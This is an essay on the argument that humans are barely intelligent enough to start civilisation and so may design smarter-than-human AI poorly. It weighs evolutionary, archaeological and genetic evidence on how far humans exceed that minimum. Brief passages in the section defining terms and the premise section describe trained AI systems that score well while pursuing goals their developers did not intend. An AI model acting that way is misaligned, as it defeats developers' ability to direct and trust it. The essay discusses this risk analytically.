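# Are Humans Close to the Least Intelligent Possible Designers of Smarter-than-Human AI?

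## What the claim says and what it would have to show

Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that humans evolved only just enough intelligence to start a technological civilisation, and that such a species will probably do a bad job of designing machines smarter than itself. If the argument is sound, we have reason to expect trouble from smarter-than-human AI even if everyone working on it is careful and well-meaning. Critics dispute almost every part of it. Some doubt that raw intelligence matters much compared with inherited knowledge, and others doubt that "least intelligent" describes anything real.

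### Where the claim comes from

The best-known wording of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that humans are not the smartest species biology could produce and are better regarded as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", holding that position because they reached it first, not because they suit it especially well. In a short 2009 essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, he had already called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, since every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind.

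A version of the claim had also appeared by 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon (2010) asked why people pursue their own goals so ineptly. Many, for instance, will train for years "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. She answered that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence". She guessed that perhaps 5% of people could follow, in words, why it helps to ask what they are trying to achieve and how they would know if they had achieved it. Even those people, she wrote, do not ask these questions automatically, because their verbal reasoning is better developed than the motives that drive their behaviour.

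Salamon made the remark about the cusp in passing, in a post about self-improvement. One commenter on the post turned it into an argument. Almost no time on evolution's scale separates the first people capable of general reasoning from people today, so people today should be about as stupid as a species can be while some of its members can still transform the world. This claim is about a species' ablest members and leaves the average open. Another commenter, timtyler, replied by quoting a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essays shaped the forum. Yudkowsky placed humans, with their "tiny little brains", at the very beginning of the history of minds and compared their clumsiness to that of the first replicator.

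The replicator is the first molecule that made copies of itself. A LessWrong post, *What is the Singularity Summit?*, explains that before this molecule existed, no process on Earth could produce anything as improbable as a mouse, and that the molecule itself had to arise by chance. Something that arises by chance is unlikely to be a good example of its kind. It only has to work well enough to start the next process, and Yudkowsky's comparison gives human minds the same role.

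### The terms

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes, across many kinds of problem. Generality is the breadth of new problems a mind can learn to solve, not how much it already knows. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the difference with two people new to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, plan around rush hour and perhaps lay out the streets of another town. The supplement treats generality as a matter of degree. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue could play only chess, while the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo also mastered chess and Atari games. The supplement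 acknowledges that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality.

A smarter-than-human system is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. Its designer is whatever produces it, which could be a person, a research community, another AI or, in principle, natural selection.

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and run an automatic procedure that changes those numbers until the outputs score well. Alignment means making the resulting system pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. A high score in training does not guarantee alignment, and much of the worry about AI concerns systems that score well without being aligned.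 In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky argued that rating a system's behaviour with thumbs up or thumbs down will not produce a mind whose good conduct carries over to conditions where it is smarter than its trainers. He added that people need not accept his forecast of particular disasters, and need only expect that the first serious attempt will not go very well.

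### Three claims in one sentence

Bostrom's sentence is about starting a civilisation, which happens long before the AI development that people fear. People who repeat the sentence often mean that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed for one of three different things: starting a technological civilisation, building a smarter-than-human system at all, or building one well.

The claim about civilisation is the one we can test most directly against history. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, another LessWrong essay, sets out the usual reasoning that if humans found the problems of civilised life easy, they probably could have developed civilisation earlier. It then raises the right question, which is how much the date depended on intelligence and how much on other conditions.

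The claim about building follows from the claim about civilisation if humans succeed in building smarter-than-human AI. Let C be the lowest ability at which a species can start a technological civilisation, B the lowest at which it can build a smarter-than-human system, and H the ability of humans. B cannot be lower than C, because building such a system requires a technological civilisation. If humans build one, B cannot be higher than H. B then lies between C and H, so if H is only slightly above C, it is also only slightly above B. Together, these two results make up the minimum claim that humans are close to the lowest intelligence at which a species can start a technological civilisation and go on to build smarter-than-human AI.

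The weak point in that derivation is its assumption that H stays constant. Overshoot is the amount by which a species' ability exceeds the minimum needed to build something by the time it has built it, and a species might gain a good deal of overshoot between its first towns and its first AI laboratory. In the LessWrong thread under Salamon's post, a commenter named John_Maxwell argued that if surroundings substantially affect intelligence, technology has already raised the average modern person well past any threshold. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, put the threshold hundreds of thousands of years in the past and credited most of the growth since then to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people learn from one another and that each generation improves beyond what one person could invent.

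John_Maxwell also denied that there was a finish line, because intelligence varies continuously and chimpanzees have some culture. This objection is less damaging. Vladimir_Nesov answered that other living apes would never build an open-ended technological civilisation without genetic change. Just as water warms continuously but boils at a particular temperature, ability can vary smoothly while its results change abruptly.

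Let W be the lowest ability at which a species can build the system *well*. W cannot be lower than B, but it could equal B or be far above it, and the dates of the first farms and cities are not direct evidence of which. If humans were just above W, that would be rather good news, because they would be able to build the system well. The pessimistic argument requires that humans reach B but fall short of W, and the derivation above does not settle whether they do. A person could accept everything Bostrom wrote about the origin of civilisation and still think that humans will build safe machines.

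### A designer with no intelligence at all

Read literally, the idea that humans are the least intelligent possible designers of a powerful mind is false, and the human mind is the counterexample. Natural selection, which has no goals or foresight, produced it from chemistry through copying, random variation and the survival of whatever copies itself best. Bostrom himself points out that blind evolution has produced general intelligence at least once, and infers that programmers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same far more efficiently. But it also means that a mind like ours can arise without any intelligence behind it, given enough time and a planet full of organisms. There is no obvious reason why the same process could not have gone on to produce something smarter.

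Deliberate design does not always outperform natural selection. NancyLebovitz, in the LessWrong thread, observed that selection and human intelligence can each do things the other cannot, and that as far as she knew, people had no idea how to deliberately create an organism that would outcompete its wild relatives. In *Dream Presentation* (2026), an essay on the blog Do the Math written as an exchange between a speaker and a heckler, the speaker concludes that even Einstein was dumb because humans, alone or together, could not design a working ecology. The observation about ecologies is fair, but the conclusion is strange, because the same test would make the process that did produce them brilliant, though it has no thoughts at all. The example does show that the power to produce complicated things can exist without any ability to understand them.

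The claim therefore has to be about deliberate designers working within centuries or perhaps millennia, not the hundreds of millions of years that natural selection took to produce brains. Even then, the minimum intelligence required depends on how much time the designers have. A less intelligent species that kept good records and tried one variation after another for a million years might achieve what a more intelligent one achieves in three centuries. Any estimate of the least intelligent possible designer, and any comparison of humans with that designer, therefore assumes a deadline. Like natural selection, training can produce working systems without anyone first understanding how they work, so it lowers the ability that human designers need.

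"Stupidest possible" is also too strong. Nobody supposes that a species slightly less able than *Homo sapiens* would never have built a civilization, and the LessWrong commenter of 2010 wrote only that humans were "roughly" as stupid as they could be. "Close" is defensible, but anyone defending the claim should explain how close.

### The argument in premises

With those restrictions in place, the argument runs as follows.

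1. The first species to start a technological civilisation is likely to be close to the lowest intelligence at which any species could.
2. Its ability to do science is a by-product of abilities that evolution favoured for other reasons, such as making tools and managing social life.
3. Its limits bind when it turns to designing minds, because knowledge, tools and institutions do not make up for them.
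4. The smarter-than-human systems that it designs will therefore be poor.
5. A poorly designed smarter-than-human system is dangerous.

A species might be only just intelligent enough to build a civilisation and yet be superb at science, if evolution had selected it for science. The premise about by-products is that evolution did not select humans this way. If evolution never tested human brains on physics or computer science, human talent for those subjects is a by-product of selection for other things, and there is no reason to expect it to be far above the minimum needed. It could still be far above the minimum, so the premise supports the conclusion without proving it.

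The argument depends much more on the premise that limits bind. The first bridge builders may have been barely able to build bridges, and many of their bridges must have fallen down, but later builders learned from the failures and bridges now stand. The first builders' limits were weak evidence of how good bridges would become after many corrections. So proponents have to show that smarter-than-human AI differs from bridges, either because the problem is too hard for accumulated experience to solve or because the first bad failure would leave nobody able to learn from it. Yudkowsky's emphasis on the first critical attempt is meant to support the second reason.

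Writers also disagree about whether thinking is the bottleneck. Bostrom's 2009 essay made brain power the chief limit on progress. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) takes nearly the opposite view. He calls the faith that more intelligence will by itself bring more progress "thinkism", and argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. If he is also right about AI research, the limits of human intelligence might slow it only a little, because designers at every level of intelligence would spend most of their time waiting for the same experiments.

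A design can be poor in two ways. The system may be wasteful, needing far more computing power or data than a better design would, or it may pursue something other than what its developers intended. People who call human designs poor often have evidence of waste, but waste is not what makes a powerful machine dangerous. A car that burns too much fuel still goes where the driver steers it. To show that poor design leads to danger, the argument needs evidence of alignment faults, or a reason to think that designers who leave so much waste will leave alignment faults too.

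### The floor and the ceiling

*How intelligent are we?* (2018), a blog post on Technically Exists, argues that humans are far less intelligent than is physically possible because they have roughly the minimum intelligence for a technological civilisation. This inference is common, but it does not belong in the argument. The conclusion may well be true, but it does not follow, because being near the minimum does not show how far away the maximum is. Similarly, a pilot flying just above stalling speed, the slowest speed at which an aeroplane can stay up, cannot work out the top speed from that. Near the aircraft's maximum altitude, the two speeds can almost meet.

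The least intelligence needed to design smarter-than-human AI may be close to the most intelligence possible. Kelly asks what evidence anyone has that the limit of intelligence is not us, or only a short distance beyond us. James Miles goes further and argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that we are the limit. Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that humans have reached the peak of what a biological brain could do, but this is an additional claim, and supporting it requires measuring headroom, the distance between human performance at a task and the best performance possible. If there were no headroom in designing AI, it would make no sense to complain that humans do it poorly, because no better designers would be possible.

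### Whether there is a scale to be at the bottom of

The claim assumes that one can rank minds from less to more intelligent, which Kelly denies. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and nobody has a measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus. Kelly thinks intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking that vary separately, and that human minds are one odd bundle among a vast number of possible ones. He considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase, and if he is right, "close to the least intelligent" is meaningless too.

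Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) state the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The possible goals and environments are enormously varied, and a mind can be good with some and hopeless with others. Giving a mind a single score requires sorting tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and for every scheme that does this, another equally plausible one gives a very different answer. Humans look like the standard case of general intelligence partly because humans chose the tests. People learn language easily, but they find abstract logic hard and can hold very little in mind at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be "strange" intelligences, with superhuman insight in some areas and absurd mistakes in others.

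In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a single score without hand-picked weights. Their measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate, weighting each by 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. But K depends on the programming language, so the choice of language brings back some of the arbitrariness the formula was meant to remove.

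This is a good objection to claims about intelligence in general, but the argument about designers needs only an ordering by ability to do AI research. One research community ranks above another if it gets the same results sooner and catches flaws that the other misses. Nobody has to rank squirrels to make that comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own view allows for such an ordering, since they hold that intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, and the goal of interest here is AI research. Two communities with different strengths might not rank either way, but that doesn't hurt the argument as long as some possible designers would do better than humans at every part of the work.

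This retreat undermines the derivation that placed B between C and H. Without general intelligence as a common measure, C and B measure different abilities, so being barely adequate at farming, metalwork and government no longer implies being barely adequate at designing minds. Anyone making the claim would have to show that these abilities are correlated, at least in creatures like us. The same problem arises within AI research, where the skills needed to make a system powerful may differ from those needed to work out what it will do once it is powerful.

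## Why the first technological species may be close to the minimum

Civilisation develops much faster than brains evolve. Technically Exists puts the change from chimpanzee-like brains to human ones at about 5 million years, while farming is only about 12,000 years old, about 0.25% of that time. If our ancestors' ability was rising slowly when it first became sufficient for civilisation, and civilisation followed soon after, it had little time to rise further. The first city builders would then have been just above the minimum, and so would the people building AI only a few thousand years later.

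This reasoning also applies to species other than humans. A much cleverer species could start a civilisation too, but its less clever ancestors would normally have started one first.

### How far a species can overshoot

Let C again be the lowest ability at which a species can start a technological civilisation. Suppose that evolution raises ability in steps no larger than s, at a rate no higher than r, and that civilisation starts a time d after ability first reaches C. Just before the crossing, ability was below C, so the step that crossed the line left it no higher than C + s. During the delay it rose by at most r × d. Therefore:

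overshoot ≤ (r × d) + s

Purely as an illustration, brain volume can stand in for ability. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, volume rose over the past 3 million years from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an early relative with an ape-sized brain, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. Using the lower figure, the rise is 900 cubic centimetres, an average of 300 per million years. At that rate, a delay of 300,000 years, about the age of our species, allows an overshoot of 90 cubic centimetres, or a tenth of the total rise. A delay of 50,000 years allows 15 cubic centimetres, or a sixtieth.

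The step s adds little if evolution works gene by gene. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses a standard formula for how many generations a favourable gene takes to spread: twice the natural logarithm of the population, divided by the gene's advantage. A gene with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 would take 2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03, or about 875 generations. At 25 years each, that is about 22,000 years, during which brain volume would grow by less than 7 cubic centimetres at the average rate. Many genes spread at once, so each would account for only part of that growth.

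The illustration is weak in assuming that brains grew at a constant rate. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined measurements of 233 fossils and found that brains grew in two bursts, from about 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. If all 900 cubic centimetres of growth came in those 1.2 million years, brains grew by about 750 cubic centimetres per million years during the bursts, and every overshoot becomes two and a half times as large.

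| Delay | Overshoot at the average rate | Overshoot at the burst rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | 15 cm³ | 38 cm³ |
| 100,000 years | 30 cm³ | 75 cm³ |
| 300,000 years | 90 cm³ | 225 cm³ |

Even the burst rate is an average over a long period. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-run rate, but that most of these changes cancelled out. A population under steady selection for a few thousand years could in principle have changed much faster than the table allows. For the estimate to be safe, r must be the fastest rate that evolution sustained during the actual delay, and nobody knows that rate.

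Researchers also disagree about how large the steps were. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in later lineages, which fits small steps well. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead describes frequent periods of no change and a pattern too uneven for the smooth growth expected from processes within a species. If new species tended to arrive with noticeably larger brains, s might be tens of cubic centimetres, and the bound would be looser but still hold.

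### Why brain volume is a poor measure of ability

The illustration relies on brain volume, which is a bad guide to how able the first farmers were. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average brain volume in our species reached 1,499 cubic centimetres late in the Old Stone Age and has since shrunk. Measured by volume, people lost some of their overshoot before farming began. But as Yudkowsky points out, a brain that does the same work more efficiently can shrink without making its owner any less able.

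Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains process information. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease may account for part of that correlation. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres.

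This matters most for s. A small genetic change could produce a large change in ability, for instance by completing the capacity for language. Yudkowsky argues that evolution builds complicated machinery slowly, because a gene that helps only in the presence of another gene cannot spread until the other is common. He also observes that human brains still look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. That is a good reason to expect small genetic steps, but the formula requires small steps in ability. If one late change took our ancestors from well below C to well above it, humans could be far above the minimum even without any delay. Fossils cannot rule this out, because skulls preserve a brain's size but very little of its wiring.

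### The long wait for farming

The length of the delay is easier to study. These are the usual dates, most of them approximate.

| Development | Date |
|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens*, in Africa | about 300,000 years ago |
| Behavioural modernity (ornaments, art, varied tools) | common by 50,000 years ago, with African examples from 100,000 years ago or earlier |
| Main spread of modern humans out of Africa | over the last 50,000 years |
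| Farming, in several regions independently | from about 12,000 years ago |
| Industry | about 250 years ago |

By these dates, our species went without farming for about 96% of its history. This is a difficulty for the view that civilisation arises soon after a species becomes capable of it. Either people were not yet able to farm for most of that time, or they were able but some other condition was missing.

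The independent inventions of farming suggest that people had the innate ability to farm long before they did, and that something else was missing. People in the Fertile Crescent were growing wheat and barley about 12,000 years ago. Within a few thousand years people in Mexico were growing squash and maize, although rising seas had cut the Americas off from Asia by then. Farming began separately in ten or more places. If each population had first needed its own genetic changes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for so many to acquire them at almost the same time. It is much more likely that their common ancestors already had the ability when they began to spread around the world. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* places that spread in the last 50,000 years, so the ability had probably existed for about 40,000 years before anyone used it to farm.

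Climate may explain the delay. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001), Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that nobody could have lived by farming during the last ice age. The climate was dry, carbon dioxide was too scarce for plants to grow well, and temperatures swung sharply within a lifetime or less, so a crop that fed one generation might fail the next. Once the climate became warmer, wetter and steadier, they argued, farming was bound to spread in the long run, because farmers could feed more people on the same land and displaced or converted their neighbours.

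If they are right, C depends on the climate. A cleverer species might have found a way to farm during the ice age, and the end of the ice age lowered the ability required. When the threshold drops, a species can end up well above it, however slowly its own ability is rising. The delay in the formula therefore has to be measured from when people could first have farmed *in a good climate*, even if no good climate was available.

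The warm period before the last ice age offers a rough test of when humans became able to farm. It lasted about 15,000 years, longer than the whole time since farming began, and ended about 115,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* already existed during that period but left no sign of farming. If the climate was as suitable as ours, people then lacked something other than good weather, and the ice age can explain only the last 100,000 years or so of the delay. The test is rough because the earlier climate may have been less steady, and there were few people around to try farming.

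The small number of people may have been the problem. In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas simulated groups that learned skills from one another imperfectly. Below a certain density of connected groups, people lost complicated skills faster than they improved them. Using population estimates from genetic data, they found that modern behaviour appeared in Africa and Europe at similar densities, though tens of thousands of years apart. If so, people could have been clever enough for a very long time, perhaps since the origin of the species, but had too little contact with other groups to maintain complicated skills. Powell and his colleagues were explaining ornaments and tools, though, and extending their result to farming requires a further assumption. A later section on culture covers how far a larger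 and better connected population can make up for less able individuals.

### Whether people kept evolving

A third explanation for the delay is that people kept evolving, and that the ability to farm or build cities came late. Until recently, most geneticists thought natural selection had changed humans little in the last few tens of thousands of years. Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought* reports that earlier studies of ancient DNA had found only about 21 cases of directional selection, in which a gene variant becomes steadily more or less common because it affects survival or reproduction.

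In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) found evidence of directional selection on 479 genetic variants. They studied DNA from 15,836 people who had lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each variant, they predicted how common it should be in a person's population from the person's relatedness to everyone else in the sample, then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. A steady trend over time that remains after accounting for relatedness is good evidence of selection, because migration and chance are less likely to produce one.

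The same team then looked at genetic predictors of complex traits, which add up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in people alive today. Over ten thousand years, the predictors rose by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence test scores, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. The predictor of brain volume showed no trend, which is another reason to distrust volume as a measure of intelligence.

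These numbers probably don't track ability directly. If they did, evolution would have been moving far too fast for us to assume that little changed after farming began. We have no intelligence test scores from the Bronze Age to check them against, and Akbari and colleagues warn that they cannot tell which trait selection was favouring. Many of the variants involved also affect the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on people's bodies and changed the predictor of test scores as a side effect. That predictor also captures only part of the difference between living people's scores, so a shift of 0.74 standard deviations in it does not mean that scores shifted by the same amount. Infobae's *La evolución humana se aceleró en los últimos 10.000 años* (2026) quotes two outside geneticists. Iain Mathieson found the evidence for individual variants solid but had reservations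 about the complicated traits, while Shamil Sunyaev thought it very hard to guess what biology explained the statistical signal.

Migration can also look like selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* traced height differences between northern and southern Europe to differing amounts of ancestry from herders of the eastern steppe, with no apparent role for selection. Akbari and colleagues seem to have dealt with this problem reasonably well. Their correction removed an apparent trend in height but not the trend in the schooling predictor, which also appeared when they used weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is separate.

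Even taken at face value, the result does not explain why farming came so late. In *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with the geneticist David Reich, Dwarkesh Patel dates most of the rise in the cognitive predictor to between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, long after the first farms and after the first cities. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* studied DNA from 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, going back nearly 19,000 years. Its predictor of general cognition also rose over that time, but a predictor of language ability, based on parts of the genome that had changed quickly in our ancestors, stayed level. So the genetic basis of language may have been in place long before farming.

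Selection during the last 10,000 years is more relevant to AI. It could not have helped the first farmers reach C, but it might have carried their descendants further above it. The evidence comes only from West Eurasia, and the trend has sometimes reversed. Akbari and colleagues cite a study of Iceland in which the schooling predictor fell during the last century. Any addition to overshoot is therefore uncertain, and the 0.74 does not measure its size.

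### Hands, land and fire

Dolphins and octopuses show that intelligence alone is not enough to start a civilisation. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay on LessWrong, treats them as animals that evolved high intelligence independently of us. Our last common ancestor with dolphins was a small mammal from the time of the dinosaurs, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably less than a centimetre long. Readers pointed out that neither animal was likely to build much, because dolphins have no limb that can handle objects finely, and octopuses live alone and die after mating, so they cannot teach their young.

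Living in the sea makes it harder for even intelligent animals to develop technology. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan, 2023) notes that whales, dolphins, octopuses and their relatives show abilities including self-control, tool use and telling numbers apart, but that water limits them in several ways. Water is about 800 times as dense as air, so moving through it at a given speed takes far more energy. Even in pure water an animal can see only about 80 metres, which leaves less scope for planning ahead. Sea animals also cannot use fire to cook or smelt metal. Hot volcanic vents might replace fire in principle, but Lingam and colleagues know of no concrete example of a substitute.

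The order in which a species overcomes these obstacles matters to the threshold argument. A species that already has hands, dry land and fire will start a civilisation when its ability becomes just sufficient. If sufficient ability comes first, it can keep rising for millions of years before the species acquires the rest. A dolphin lineage that returned to land and grew hands, for example, might start its civilisation with far more ability than it needed.

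Our ancestors had hands and lived on land long before they had large brains, and they may have used fire as early as 1.5 million years ago, though the date is uncertain. All of this was in place before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Of the requirements discussed here, only a suitable climate and a dense enough population could have come after our ancestors were intelligent enough to develop technology, so the example of dolphins gives little reason to think that humans far exceeded the minimum.

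### Large brains that built nothing

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours but never farmed. Elephant brains weigh about 5 kilograms, compared with 1.4 for human brains, and have about 257 billion neurons. If brain size determined intelligence, both would be counterexamples to the idea that a species develops civilisation soon after it becomes intelligent enough to do so.

The elephant is the easier case. Nearly all of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, including that of the trunk. Its cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and planning, has only about 5 billion neurons, roughly a third as many as ours. Elephants also lack most of the other things a technological species needs.

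Neanderthals are harder to dismiss, since they had hands, tools and fire. Perhaps their brains were less able than their size suggests. Or they may have been able enough but too few, living in small, isolated groups in a harsh climate until they died out about 40,000 years ago, before the present warm period began. If so, sufficient ability is older than the worldwide spread of modern humans, and the delay is longer. Reich proposes in his interview with Dwarkesh that Neanderthals descend from the same expanding population as modern humans and differ mainly in which older humans they mixed with. His proposal is new and unorthodox, but if it is right, Neanderthals and modern humans may have inherited much of their ability from a shared source some 300,000 years ago.

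### Average people and AI researchers

The few people who do AI research are not a random sample. If research ability follows a bell curve and researchers come from the top one in a thousand, they are at least 3.1 standard deviations above the average. At Gingerich's long-run rate, 300,000 years of evolution moved brain size by only about 1.25 standard deviations. Research ability and brain size are different things, but the comparison suggests that differences between living people may be larger than anything evolution added during the delay. Yudkowsky often illustrates the far end of the range with the mathematician John von Neumann, who did far more than twice an average scientist's work with a brain nowhere near twice the usual size.

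This is a fair objection to anyone who infers from ordinary people's muddled thinking, such as the examples Salamon described, that AI researchers must be muddled too. It weakens the minimum claim less, because a species can build a smarter-than-human system only if some of its members can do the research, so the threshold B already depends on its most able members. If the work requires people at the level of one in a thousand, a species whose best researchers only just reach that level is still close to the minimum, however much more able they are than the rest of their species.

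Population growth does give modern humans some extra margin above the minimum. On the same bell curve, the ablest of 5 million people, a plausible world population when farming began, would be about 5 standard deviations above the average, and the ablest of today's 8 billion would be a little over 6. Bell curves are unreliable that far from the average, and early farming probably depended more on many ordinary people than on one genius. Still, a species can gain able researchers by having more children, even if its average ability doesn't rise.

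### How much overshoot the evidence allows

The independent inventions of farming point to a delay of at least 40,000 years. If people did not farm in the previous warm period because they were not yet able to, the delay was no more than about 100,000 years. If they were able but too few, it could be as long as the history of our species, or longer if Neanderthals were able too. In the brain-volume illustration, delays of 40,000 to 300,000 years correspond to an overshoot of 12 to 90 cubic centimetres at the average rate, and up to 225 if brains grew at the burst rate throughout. This is about 1% to 25% of the growth since *Australopithecus*.

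So the first premise is plausible as a claim about evolutionary time. Humans took much longer to evolve the ability to start a civilisation than they then had to evolve beyond it. Whether they were also only slightly more *able* than necessary depends on how much ability the last small genetic changes added, and the evidence from skulls and DNA doesn't rule out a large increase.

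## How minds shaped by tools and social life came to do science

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that it could not explain the human mind. He reasoned that selection makes a species only slightly better than its rivals and cannot prepare it for future needs. Yet by his figures, foragers' brains were about five-sixths as large as those of Europeans, even though he estimated that a good mathematician outperformed some foragers at mathematics by more than a thousand to one. He inferred that foragers' brains were capable of far more than their lives required. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them, and concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human development.

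Much of Wallace's evidence was bad. He treated skull size as a measure of intellect and ranked peoples by it, and he believed that hunters needed hardly more forethought than wolves. But the puzzle he raised doesn't depend on that evidence. Children whose grandparents were all foragers can learn algebra at school, so the ability to learn it existed before algebra did and can't have evolved for that purpose.

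The argument about human designers answers Wallace by treating scientific ability as a by-product of selection for other work. An early reply to him, *Man and Natural Selection*, suggested something similar. People can tame and teach many animals, which suggests that brain power beyond what a creature habitually uses is common in nature. Selection favours an organ for what it does in the ancestral environment, but the organ can usually do other things too, just as hands that evolved for gripping branches can hold a pen. Still, quantum mechanics is much further from hunting than fetching a newspaper is from herding, so scientific ability needs a more detailed explanation.

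### Tools and prey

Wallace's first mistake was to think that foraging is easy. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker points out that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it. Prey evolve speed or armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences over many generations. Humans can work out how a defence operates and invent a trap, a weapon or a method of cooking the poison away within a single lifetime, which is too fast for plants and prey to evolve new defences in response.

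Pinker argues that people manage this way of life by combining intuitive theories of objects, living things and other minds as needed. A fixed set of instincts would not be enough, because the problems change with every habitat and kind of prey. Learning to use these theories well takes a long time. Pinker cites data showing that hunter-gatherer men do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18 and do not reach peak production until 32.

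Making tools calls for similar reasoning. To make a stone-tipped spear, a person has to shape the point, cut a shaft, prepare glue or binding and join the parts in the right order, and the work brings in no food until the spear is finished. The maker has to think about causes nobody can see, such as a flaw inside the stone, and imagine what each part will be for before it can be used. People who design experiments also plan many steps ahead, reason about hidden causes and build things for uses that do not yet exist.

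Vaesen (2012), in *The cognitive bases of human tool use*, compared humans with other primates on nine capacities used in tool use: hand-eye coordination, a flexible sense of the body's boundaries, causal reasoning, understanding what a tool is for, executive control (the ability to plan and hold back impulses), social learning, teaching, social intelligence and language. He found striking differences between humans and great apes in eight of them. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a smaller gap, because researchers have now found most of the supposedly unique features of human social learning in other species, with humans at the high end of a continuum. The by-product premise can hold in either case, because it requires only that toolmaking made these capacities advantageous.

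François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud gave more weight to physical understanding in *The elephant in the room* (2020), where they argued that technology depends above all on technical reasoning, the ability to work out what will happen when one object acts on another and to apply that understanding to new objects. Osiurak's research on people with damage to the left side of the brain supports the idea. Those who have trouble using familiar tools also tend to have trouble with mechanical puzzles that involve unfamiliar ones, which would be surprising if people used familiar tools only by remembered habit.

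Pain (2022), in *Evidence, Inference and Human Evolution*, takes a position between this view and the view that culture is the main explanation. He argues that studies of animals and ancient tools count against the claim that only humans understand causes, but that social learning cannot be the whole explanation because experiments also link causal reasoning to success at toolmaking.

### Rivals who think back

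Unlike shaping a stone, outwitting a human rival may become harder as people become cleverer. This idea is central to the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's 1976 essay *The Social Function of Intellect*. Apes in laboratories solve problems that seem harder than any they face when finding food in a forest, and Humphrey proposed that they need their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another. An animal in a group has to predict how others will respond to its actions while they make predictions about it. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which a good plan has to allow for the opponent's plans.

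Suppose Ann has hidden some food from Ben. She has to keep track of where Ben thinks the food is, which may not be where it is. If Ben suspects her, she also has to consider what he thinks she wants him to believe. She is placing one thought inside another, a form of recursion, and reasoning from premises she knows to be false. Physicists also reason from premises they don't believe when they work out what would happen if a rival's theory were true.

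In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested how such abilities could have led to others. In his account, modelling other minds improved our ancestors' models of their own minds, which supported recursion, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, which increased the advantage of outwitting people. He called this an "unoriginal guess" and ended the list with "or something", so it is not evidence for any particular order of events. He also argued more generally that steady natural selection can produce what looks like a jump if each improvement makes the next one more useful. Such a cascade could have made late genetic changes add more ability than earlier ones of the same size, which would leave humans further above the minimum.

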